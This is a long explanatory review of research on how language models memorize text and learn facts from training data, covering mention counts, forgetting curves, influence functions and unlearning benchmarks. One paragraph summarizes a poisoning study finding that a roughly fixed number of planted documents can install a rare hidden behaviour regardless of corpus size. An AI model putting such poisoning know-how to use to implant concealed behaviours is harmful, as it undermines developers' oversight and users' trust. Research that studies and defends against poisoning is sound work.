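Studies that count only exact copies in a model's training data miss slightly altered versions of the same text. In a 2024 paper, Shilov and colleagues sampled passages that occur between 32 and 1,024 times in the Pile, the corpus used to train the GPT-Neo models that Carlini and colleagues tested. Almost 30% of the passages had at least one other version with no more than four tokens changed, and 10% had more of these versions than exact copies. An unlearning method whose forget set lists only exact copies would miss these versions too, and may leave the text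 in the model.

### Repetition in fill-in-the-middle training

The effect of a copy also depends on how training presents it. Some developers, especially those building coding models, use fill-in-the-middle training. They cut a text at two points and move the middle to the end, so that the model learns to predict it from the text that originally surrounded it.

In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two three-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens. About 95% of the training text came from web pages and the rest from Project Gutenberg books. They divided the book excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810 and repeated each group a different number of times, from 1 to 128. They also made sure that the excerpts in each group were about equally predictable to a model trained only on web pages.

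The researchers trained one model on all the text in the normal order. For the other, they rearranged half of the web pages and all of the book excerpts, and cut each copy of an excerpt at different random points. The two models performed almost equally well on eight standard tests.

The researchers then prompted both models with 100 tokens from an excerpt and counted the next 32 as extractable if the model assigned them a probability of at least 0.001. Of about 337,000 such passages, 3,279 were extractable from the ordinary model and 2,230 from the fill-in-the-middle model. For excerpts with 128 copies, however, more passages were extractable from the fill-in-the-middle model.

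Extraction from the ordinary model rose with repetition but then began to level off, consistent with the logarithmic pattern Carlini and colleagues had found. Extraction from the fill-in-the-middle model started lower and rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies. It eventually overtook extraction from the ordinary model, though this took more copies for longer passages. Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that ordinary training reinforces the same sequence every time, whereas the fill-in-the-middle model learns a different partial reconstruction from each rearranged copy.

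The hundredth copy adds less than the tenth on the ordinary curve, but about as much as the tenth on the other curve. The benefit of deleting one copy of a frequently repeated text may therefore depend on the training method as well as the number of copies. The point where the curves cross is less certain than the general difference between them, because it comes from one model of each kind and only a small share of the passages were extractable.

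### Planted texts and ordinary documents

In most of these experiments, one copy of a text had little effect in a large corpus. But Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a roughly fixed number of planted documents can install a rare behaviour in a model, whatever the size of its corpus. The dilution that Wei and colleagues observed for books and biographies evidently does not protect against every kind of planted text. A developer therefore cannot assume that a few documents are harmless because they make up a tiny fraction of the training data. Tests on ordinary text could easily miss their effect, since the behaviour is rare.

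Planted texts also differ from most of what a model trains on. Researchers choose or invent them so that nothing else in the corpus would help the model predict them, because otherwise the copy counts would be wrong. Dora Sloan exists only in her planted biography. A real competitive diver would also appear in race results, local news and her college's alumni pages, and a model could learn much of her biography from those. Sloan's email address is like the phone number that appears only in the club newsletter, so her case is weak evidence about how a model learns widely supported facts, such as those about Paris. The passages in the mosaic experiments are even less typical, since a language model wrote them and they are unrelated to the books around them.

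Wei and colleagues used the Gutenberg books, which are real, to check whether outside support affects memorization. They expected models to memorize popular books better than little-read ones, since web pages are more likely to discuss the popular ones. They found no noticeable difference in the smaller models and only a slight one in the larger models. This gives some reassurance that the results carry over to real books, but only for the wording of short passages, since a web page can discuss a novel's plot at length without quoting it. Von Arx and Dieudonné filtered out excerpts that a model trained only on web pages already seemed to have memorized, so their experiment left out the texts with the most outside support.

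Even the Hubble models trained on paraphrases learned about each invented person only from rewordings of a single biography. A model learns a fact about a real person or place from documents written for different purposes, many of which mention it only in passing. Some researchers have planted fictional facts during training to study how models learn them, but an invented fact appears in such a range of documents only if someone writes them.

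## Counting how often a fact is mentioned

For real facts, researchers can count the mentions already in the training data and compare the counts with a model's answers. The count has to include paraphrases, which a search for identical strings would miss.

### Documents that name both things

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They used an entity linker, a program that recognizes names in a text and matches them to database entries, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of training text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

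A page about Dante's exile from Florence would also count, even if it never says where he was born. To see how often this happens, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 questions and read one counted document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. A count of ten might therefore include only three documents that give the whole answer. The count also misses pages that refer to Dante only as "the poet".

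Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (*LMEnt*, 2025) reduced the second problem by training only on English Wikipedia, a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. To find passages that mention an entity, they combined the links added by Wikipedia's editors with an entity linker and a program that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. When a language model checked the retrieved passages, it classified over 97% as mentioning the entity, compared with 84% and 27% for two kinds of search by name. The check covered only single entities, so it did not test whether a passage that mentions two entities states the fact that connects them.

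In the models that Gottesman and colleagues trained, the number of passages naming both entities in a fact predicted accuracy better than the number naming either one or the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-12B's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often an entity appeared under any name than with how often the particular name in the question appeared.

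### Accuracy and the number of documents

Kandpal and colleagues tested several families of models on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. BLOOM-176B, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the questions correctly when about ten training documents named both the entity in the question and the answer, and over 55% when about 10,000 did. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, it was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the link between frequency and accuracy appears early in the training of OLMo models and grows stronger over time.

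Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder by measuring how accurately people answered questions from a second collection when they could read the relevant Wikipedia text. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, and so were language models that had the right paragraph in their prompt. Rare facts are therefore not harder to find in a text, although they could still be harder to learn, for example because they involve unusual names.

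The BLOOM figures allow a rough estimate of how much one document contributes. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the count, each tenfold increase in documents adds about ten percentage points. Removing one of ten documents would then lower accuracy by about half a point, which means the model would lose about one in 200 such facts. Removing one of 10,000 would lower it by about 0.0004 points. Removing half of the documents would lower it by about three points, whether there were ten or 10,000 to begin with. As with copies of a string, though, the curve compares different facts, so a single fact might not follow it if documents mentioning that fact were added or removed.

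### Removing every relevant document

To test whether the documents cause the difference in accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one on all of C4 and the other on C4 with some documents removed. To choose which documents to remove, they sorted TriviaQA questions into bands by document count (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and picked 100 questions from each band. They then deleted every document they had counted for any of these questions, about 30% of C4, and compared the two models on the same questions.

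Accuracy fell most on the questions that originally had many documents. It changed little on those that had few, because the first model had already failed to answer most of them.

The experiment removed the whole pool of documents for each fact rather than a single document, so its result is consistent with the idea that widely supported facts are robust.

The comparison is imperfect because the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed, but those answers could also have suffered from the shorter training. A third model, trained without a random 30% of C4, would have shown how much of the loss came from shorter training alone. Still, a slight overall decline is unlikely to explain the large drops on well-supported questions, so the experiment is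 good evidence that the documents supporting a fact together cause the model to know it.

### What a single exposure adds

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured the effect of each exposure to a passage as it happened. They resumed training OLMo models with one billion and seven billion parameters and inserted 120 fictional passages into the training data, including one about the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. The models trained on 40 of the passages ten times in identical wording, on another 40 ten times with new wording each time, and on the last 40 only once. About 400 million tokens of ordinary text separated one exposure from the next.

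For each passage, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the last few words of sentences from the passage, paraphrases of those sentences, and sentences that required combining several of the passage's statements. The probability rose within a few steps of each exposure, then declined until the next one. It rose most for the original sentences and least for those that combined statements. The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. A version that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had trained on about 170 billion.

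The seven-billion-parameter model lost about a quarter of its total gain on the original sentences with each tenfold increase in steps since the last exposure when the exposures had been identical, and about a fifth when the wording had varied. Identical copies produced larger immediate gains, even on paraphrased sentences, but those gains faded faster. By the end of the experiment, the two sets of passages had reached similar levels. Paraphrases therefore helped the model retain these facts about as well as copies did, whereas Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases contributed much less than copies to memorizing exact wording.

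The first exposure had the largest effect. Each later exposure added a roughly constant amount to the logarithm of the probability, which means it multiplied the probability by about the same factor. If that factor is two, users wouldn't notice an exposure that raises the probability of the right answer from one in a million to two in a million, but one that raises it from 30% to 60% can make the right answer the most likely one. After that, the probability has little room to rise. This would explain why a document can matter most when a fact has a moderate number of mentions, as in the toy calculation where a model needed three copies.

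Chang and colleagues also proposed a "learnability threshold" for the gap between mentions of a fact. If a model forgets everything it gained from one mention before the next, the gains never add up, however long training continues. They estimated the threshold by extending their forgetting curves to the point where none of the gain would remain. For the larger model, this point came 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens after a mention, depending on the stage of training and the type of test. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, like the one for Llama 3.1, a fact would need about 13 to 210 evenly spaced mentions for the gains to add up.

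Those numbers are very uncertain. The researchers followed the models for less than seven billion tokens after the last exposure, so even the lowest estimate is about ten times the span they observed. When they cut the text in each training step to a sixteenth, the estimated threshold became dozens of times shorter. They add that the threshold probably varies between facts, for example with the number of related facts in the corpus. They measured only probabilities and did not ask the models to answer questions.

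### Number and variety of mentions

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied the same question by measuring how much knowledge a model can store. They trained models on invented biographies, whose information content they could calculate exactly in bits. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per parameter, and models trained on each fact 100 times stored about one. Most of the repetitions were not exact copies, because the main dataset had 50 possible sentence templates for each type of fact.

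Irrelevant text made the rarer facts much harder to learn. When the researchers added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the useful knowledge the model could store fell by a factor of 20 if it saw each fact 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it saw each fact 1,000 times. Marking the start of useful text with a special token, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", limited the drop at 100 exposures to a factor of two. A model may therefore learn a fact much better from a hundred mentions in recognizably informative sources than from a hundred scattered among advertisements.

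Allen-Zhu and Li think a single pass over Wikipedia could present the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one over Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, a million times. With that many mentions, no single page could matter much. At the other extreme, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that a model may not learn a fact at all if the fact is too rare or the model too small. That result also comes from training on invented biographies, here mixed with web text. Real facts differ in difficulty, so the thresholds for learning them probably differ too, and an average over many facts would show a gradual rise instead of a jump.

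A model can also train on a fact several times before there is any visible effect. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes three phases in training on biographies. The model first learns general patterns, such as which values are common for each kind of detail. Its performance then stays flat, and finally it begins to connect particular people with their own details. The flat period grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

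The variety of wording matters as well as the number of mentions. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of teaching new facts to existing models with four and eight billion parameters. Models trained on one repeated statement often gave answers that were only roughly right, so their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. Models trained on varied examples did better under strict marking on questions that required them to apply a fact or combine it with others. The Hubble models showed a similar advantage for paraphrased biographies. Ten newspapers that each write their own report of a local scandal may therefore support the facts better than ten that print the same agency story, although the number of mentions is the same.

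### Frequent facts forgotten and rare facts learned

A high count does not guarantee that a model retains a fact. Gottesman and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps on PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects. They considered a fact learned when the model went from answering no questions about it correctly to answering at least one, and forgotten when the reverse happened. For each interval between tests, they included only facts that had appeared in the training data during that interval.

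The model was more likely to learn frequent facts, but it also forgot more of them. Gottesman and colleagues report that it forgot 5.2% of facts whose two entities appeared together more than 1,000 times in an interval, and learned 8% of facts whose entities appeared together only 1 to 10 times.

The way documents name the entities may partly explain why the model learned some facts and not others. Among the most frequent facts, the model answered correctly more often when a larger share of the training passages named both entities directly, instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". Naming could not explain why it learned only some rare facts, because the passages about rare facts nearly always used direct names. The timing of a fact's appearance in training may also have mattered.

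Some of these changes may not reflect real learning or forgetting. A model that gives two answers almost equal probability can switch between them from one test to the next. It may also guess some rare facts correctly, such as a person's country from their surname. The models were also small. They answered only 7.4% of all PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose entities often appeared together. The result is therefore better evidence that frequency is an imperfect predictor than that large models forget well-known facts.

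### Larger models and facts they can't recall

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem of rare facts. They extrapolated the trend in BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, and concluded that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who could read the relevant text. Similarly, when Gottesman and colleagues enlarged their models from 170 million to one billion parameters, accuracy improved on facts with at least 100 shared passages but hardly changed on rarer ones.

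Later models have done better than these trends suggested. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They had tried to select only facts that a model could not guess from this text. To check whether the model could recall the fact, they asked about it without the article, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, and also where Oasis played its first concert.

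GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this test, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Wikipedia pages | Facts stored | Stored facts recalled without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
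| Least viewed | 94.5% | 63.3% |
| Most viewed | 99.5% | 84.6% |

Letting the model reason first narrowed the gap in recall from about 21 percentage points to 12.5. Calderon and colleagues conclude that large models often store rare facts but have trouble retrieving them. Larger models still store far more facts than smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% with one billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion.

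A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact was too rare for the model to learn. A model that cannot answer a question about somebody may still produce the information when the prompt contains the text surrounding it. The models may have learned some of the rare facts that the earlier studies counted as unknown, though this is less likely for the smaller models.

These results do not extend to facts that appear on only one page. Page views measure public interest, not the number of training documents, and even an obscure Wikipedia article may have copies on other sites. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) has a similar limitation. It relates recall to model size and topic frequency across 16 models, but it estimates frequency from the number of scholarly works on a topic because the models' training data was not available.

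### Four bands of support

These results divide facts into four bands by how much support they have in a particular model's training data, replacing the simple contrast between the phone number and the capital of France.

| Band | Effect of removing one document | Effect of removing all relevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| Too rare to learn | Almost none, because the model does not know the fact | Almost none |
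| Dependent on a few documents | The model may lose the fact | The model very probably loses the fact |
| Supported by many documents | Practically none | The model often loses the fact |
| Saturated | None that anyone could detect | The model probably loses the fact |

The best measurements are for the first and third bands and come from the retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues. They only show what happens when all relevant documents are removed, so the entries for removing one document are inferences.

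The second band is almost entirely inferred. The toy calculation predicts it and the planted biographies in Hubble support it, but none of these studies removed one of five real documents about a real fact. This gap is serious because the second band is where deleting a single document is most likely to change what a model learns.

Researchers have measured high accuracy on very frequent facts, but they have not tested whether a model would still know such a fact if, say, half of the documents that mention it were removed from its training data. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence that accuracy levels off. A model reproduced the details of academic papers more accurately as their citation counts rose, and above 1,248 citations it reproduced them almost word for word. Between 90 and 1,248 citations, the results varied considerably. The experiments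 by Gottesman and colleagues also suggest that frequent facts are harder to override. When a prompt said that the capital of France was Rome and then asked the model to complete the same sentence, the model was less likely to repeat the false answer if the true one had often appeared with the subject in training.

The bands have no fixed boundaries. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) found no agreed definition of rare or "long-tail" knowledge in the research it surveyed. BLOOM-176B correctly answered a quarter of the questions that had about ten relevant documents, so facts with the same count can fall into different bands. The boundaries also shift with the size of the model and its corpus.

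The phone number in the club newsletter is probably in the first band for most models. It moves to the second if the model memorizes it. Memorization is more likely if the newsletter prints the number on every page, but a mention count would not include that repetition.

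## Tracing an answer back to the documents behind it

Counting mentions identifies which documents mention a fact, but doesn't measure how much each one contributed to a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues measured these contributions by retraining, which takes too much computation for large models. Influence functions instead use a single trained model to estimate how its answer would change if a document had been given slightly more or less weight in training.

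### How influence functions work

The method comes from statistics, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Training looks for parameters that minimize the model's average prediction error, or loss, over all $N$ training documents. Suppose one document $z$ gets an extra weight $\epsilon$ in that average. A weight of $1/N$ is like adding a second copy of the document, and $-1/N$ is like removing it. The log-probability $f$ that the model gives to an answer then changes by approximately

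$$\Delta f \approx -\,\epsilon\;\nabla f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how much a small increase in each parameter would change the answer's log-probability, $f$. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ does the same for the model's loss on the document, $L(z)$. Training on the document lowers this loss by moving the parameters in the opposite direction, $-\nabla L(z)$. If this change also raises $f$, the document supports the answer.

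The Hessian matrix $H$ corrects for the rest of the training data. It describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the document's effect in directions where other documents constrain the parameters, so one more page about Paris would move the parameters very little.

The derivation assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters. Large models have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore use the formula to estimate how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit the document better or worse while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) accordingly treats influence as a measure of how a model responds to extra weight on a sentence, not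 as a direct prediction of what retraining without it would do.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) partly defend influence functions in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They study how a document changes the whole range of results that chance in training could produce, and show that influence functions can also be derived from this approach, without assuming a single best set of parameters.

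### Shortcuts for large models

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes each one with two much smaller matrices. They also leave out the attention layers. They checked the estimates on a model with 810 million parameters by comparing them with the local adjustment described above rather than with retraining.

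The other large computation is the gradient of every document. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) note in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking all the training documents for one question takes about as much computation as training the model. Both groups therefore handled dozens of questions at once and searched only a sample of the training data.

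### How widely influence spreads

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and searched at least ten million 512-token passages in most experiments. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. Since 1% of ten million passages is 100,000, even this share of the influence was spread across many passages.

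On their scale, an influence of 1 means one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. They plotted influences on the largest model's answers to eight questions. Values above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1. They conclude that the model learned these answers from many passages together.

The researchers also tested six famous quotations to check that the method could detect memorization. The most influential passages always contained the quotation, but their scores varied greatly. For part of the Gettysburg Address, the top score was 0.452, which means another copy of that passage would make the text about 57% more probable. For the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the top passage was a book review that quoted the sentence while discussing another novel. Its score was only 0.009, an increase of less than 1%. A model can therefore have memorized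 a sentence even when no single passage seems to have much influence.

The wording of the question also affects which documents rank as influential. When the model had to complete "The first President of the United States was", passages had a noticeable influence only if they mentioned the office before the name George Washington; passages with the name first had almost none. A ranking made for one question may therefore miss documents that help the model answer the same question in reverse.

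### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with simple mathematics in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they took 40 questions of each kind, ranked five million passages by influence, and looked for the answers in the 500 most influential passages.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
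|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's lower factual figure may come from the more obscure questions it was asked, such as what year Yale's Beinecke Library opened. Some of the influential passages gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese, which an English keyword search could miss.

For mathematics, the same passages tended to influence the answers to many questions of one type. For questions about the slope of a line, influential passages included a JavaScript function and an exam question that gave the formula. Each passage also contributed less to the mathematical answers than to the factual ones. This suggests that the models learned a procedure from many demonstrations, so deleting the pages that contain a particular sum would probably not stop a model from calculating it.

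Another possible explanation is that the models relied on rare passages outside the sample of 2.5 billion tokens. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because many of the intermediate answers did appear in the sample, but not in the influential passages.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that matter

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced 5,415 facts in a model with eight billion parameters, using all 365 million passages of its training data rather than a sample. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, corrects it for curvature and scales it to a standard length. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

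"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" compares TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search, and Gecko, which searches by similarity of meaning. To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a passage from each method's top ten results and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average increase in the correct answer's probability |
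|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 percentage points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 percentage points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 percentage points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had a larger effect on the model. Many of these passages support a good guess at the fact. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about a California professor also named Alemayehu. The model may have inferred an Ethiopian city from the name.

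Fewer of the passages ranked most influential stated the fact when it appeared more than 10,000 times than when it was moderately frequent. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns very frequent facts early, so the relevant passages have small gradients by the end of training. The documents a model learned its best-known facts from can therefore look unimportant. But in larger models trained on more text, the influential passages were more likely to state the fact.

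The one-step test measures what a passage adds to a finished model, not what the model would lose without it. Because of TrackStar's scaling, its scores rank passages but don't estimate how much the answer would change.

### Matching words

Text-matching tools are faster because they don't use the model's parameters. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares an answer from one of the open OLMo models with the model's full training data of 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens). In about 4.5 seconds, it finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

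If OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open pages in its training data with the same wording and judge whether they are reliable. If thousands of pages contain the sentence, the user sees only ten of them, chosen at random. Liu and colleagues warn against treating these pages as causes of the answer. The model might have given the same answer without them, for example because it also learned the fact from paraphrases.

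Small changes in wording can also make sources harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank a code snippet's source first when the snippet's variables had been renamed. Gottesman and colleagues' entity index handles rewording better, but it too only locates mentions of entities.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

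Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on factual questions that a model could no longer answer after retraining. They trained a GPT-2-type model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and gave it multiple-choice questions about 3,221 facts. Each fact linked two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, that were mentioned together at least ten times. They then removed the sentences that named both entities of a fact the model had learned, and those that named only one of the two, unless that entity was very common. They trained a second model on the remaining text.

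Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% because gains offset some of the losses. The second model failed on 261 facts that the first had learned, about 40% of the total, but correctly answered others that the first had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the second model became less likely to choose some wrong options. With most mentions of Warsaw gone, for example, it might stop choosing Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance probably explains some of the gains and losses, because the team trained only one model of each kind.

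For the facts that the second model lost, the researchers examined the ten sentences with the highest influence on each answer. Only 19% of these sentences named both entities, while 66% named just one. Some of the single-entity sentences were among those removed, so ranking them highly was not necessarily a mistake. But very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly, which the researchers attribute to how they scaled the scores.

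Other methods match retraining more closely, at least in small experiments. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, calculates how changing a document's weight would have affected every step of training. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), its predictions match the effects of removing data almost perfectly. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used it on a one-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 236 documents. In all ten runs, MAGIC correctly ranked the effects of leaving out five different subsets. This is unlikely to be luck, since a random ranking would be right only once in 120 tries, but it doesn't show that the predicted sizes were right. Fine-tuning on 236 documents is also far simpler than pretraining on billions.

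### Removing one document and removing them all

Researchers usually estimate the effect of removing a group of documents by adding up their individual influences, as MAGIC does. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that this treats each document's contribution as independent, and proposes adding a term for every pair of documents.

A small calculation, not taken from any study, illustrates the problem. Suppose a model has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answer "Paris" a probability of

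$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,7-\theta}}$$

With no supporting documents, $\theta$ is zero and $p$ is about 0.1%. If $k$ documents state the fact, training chooses the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$-k \log p + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$$

The first term rewards a high probability for "Paris", and the second keeps $\theta$ from growing without limit. With 100 documents, $p$ is 90.7%. The table compares the estimate, which adds up each removed document's influence on $\theta$, with the result of retraining.

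| Documents removed out of 100 | Estimated probability of "Paris" | Probability after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| 50 | 86% | 83% |
| 90 | 80% | 36% |
| 100 | 78% | 0.1% |

The estimated effect of removing one document is almost exactly right, but adding up the estimates for all 100 gives a badly wrong figure for removing them together. Each estimate assumes that the other 99 documents are still in the training data. Once most of them are gone, each remaining document matters far more, and a score calculated at the start cannot reflect that.

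Experiments with simpler models found errors in the same direction. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) tested tasks such as spam detection and reports that summed influences correlated with the effect of removing a group but usually underestimated it. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the total effect of related examples as much larger than the sum of their individual effects. A method can therefore accurately predict the effect of removing random subsets and still fail when someone removes every document about one fact, because removing a random subset usually leaves much of the fact's support in place.

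### Making a list of documents to delete

Searching the corpus for the digits is a more useful way to trace a phone number than ranking documents by influence. If the ranking covers only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from a corpus of 15 trillion, the sample has only about a one in 6,000 chance of including the single newsletter that contains the number. The search should also cover near-duplicates of the number.

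For a widely supported fact, an influence ranking has no natural cutoff for deletion. Even after the top documents are deleted, hundreds with scores near zero may be enough to teach the model the fact. The ranking may also include pages that never mention the fact, such as the one about the California professor, and deleting them could remove unrelated information. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) warns that influence estimates are not definitive evidence about individual examples, especially when the consequences are serious.

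A better list would start with every document that names the relevant entities, including paraphrases and translations, and use influence scores to find sources that the search missed. To test the list, the developer would have to remove all of these documents together, retrain at least a smaller model, and ask about the fact in several ways. If the model still answers correctly, the list is incomplete or the model can infer the answer from other information. If it doesn't, removing the listed documents was enough to stop that model from answering correctly, though many of them may have made no difference.

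## Unlearning tests where other documents say the same thing

Researchers usually test unlearning methods on a forget set and a retain set that share no information. In web text the two often overlap, so the method has to remove a document's influence without removing what the model also learned from other documents.

### Removing a document but keeping the facts it shares

*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a New York Times article reporting that "A 6.2 magnitude earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday". A Wikipedia article describes the same event as a strong tremor in the Japanese capital at the start of the week. If the newspaper requests deletion and the Wikipedia article stays, a model retrained without the newspaper article could still learn that an earthquake hit Tokyo. Unlearning should therefore remove the newspaper's wording but not that fact. Wikipedia's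 sentence doesn't give the magnitude, so unlearning should remove that too unless another retained document includes it.

In a real corpus, nobody knows exactly which facts the two sets share. Jeung and colleagues therefore invented 120 professors with 20 facts each, such as a birthplace, an office number and a hobby. They had GPT-4 write each professor's profile in five styles, including an interview and a numbered list, and compiled the profiles into five long documents. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, in a different style each time. Each document also contains all five profiles of 12 professors who appear in no other document. Each training pass over the five documents therefore includes five profiles of every professor, so shared facts appear no more often than unique ones.

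The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all five documents and chose one as the forget set. They fine-tuned a second copy on the other four to serve as the reference model for document-level removal.

The evaluation used seven measures. Two check whether the model has lost the deleted document's wording and the facts about the 12 professors found only in that document. Three check whether it has kept the facts about the shared professors, the facts found only in the retained documents, and its performance on six general tests. The last two use a membership inference attack to check whether the model treats the deleted and retained documents as the reference model does.

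Most of the nine methods they tested balance two goals in a single loss:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, the second falls as it gets better at the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, uses only the first term and runs ordinary training in reverse. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as rejected answers. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set. The task vector method trains the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting parameter change from the original model. TAU combines gradient ascent with a task vector. The other four methods add a retain term to gradient ascent or NPO.

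The table gives the results for five methods. All scores measure overlap with the correct answer or the original text, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Wording of deleted document | Facts only in deleted document | Shared facts | Facts only in retained documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.8 | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Reference model | 35.5 | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 22.5 | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
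| NPO | 40.5 | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 44.5 | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Task vector | 33.3 | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |
| TAU | 12.5 | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

None of the nine methods came close to the reference model, which had never trained on the document. Gradient ascent, the best at forgetting, still left the model with far more of the unique facts than the reference model had, and it destroyed about half of the model's ability to answer questions about the shared facts. Seven methods reduced the overlap in wording below the reference model's level. A deletion request doesn't require that much, so a lower score is not always better.

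The researchers stopped each method after the first pass in which the score for facts found only in retained documents fell below 70, so part of the damage comes from the test itself. The comparison between the last two columns is more informative. Relative to the reference model, scores fell more for shared facts than for facts found only in retained documents under eight methods, and by about the same amount under RMU. Evidently, the methods had trouble removing a professor's profile without also removing facts about the professor that appear in other documents.

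When Jeung and colleagues raised $\alpha$, the weight on the retain set, from 0.5 to 2 in one method, the model kept more of the shared facts. Raising it to 5 brought little further improvement. At the higher weights, the model also kept more of the unique facts.

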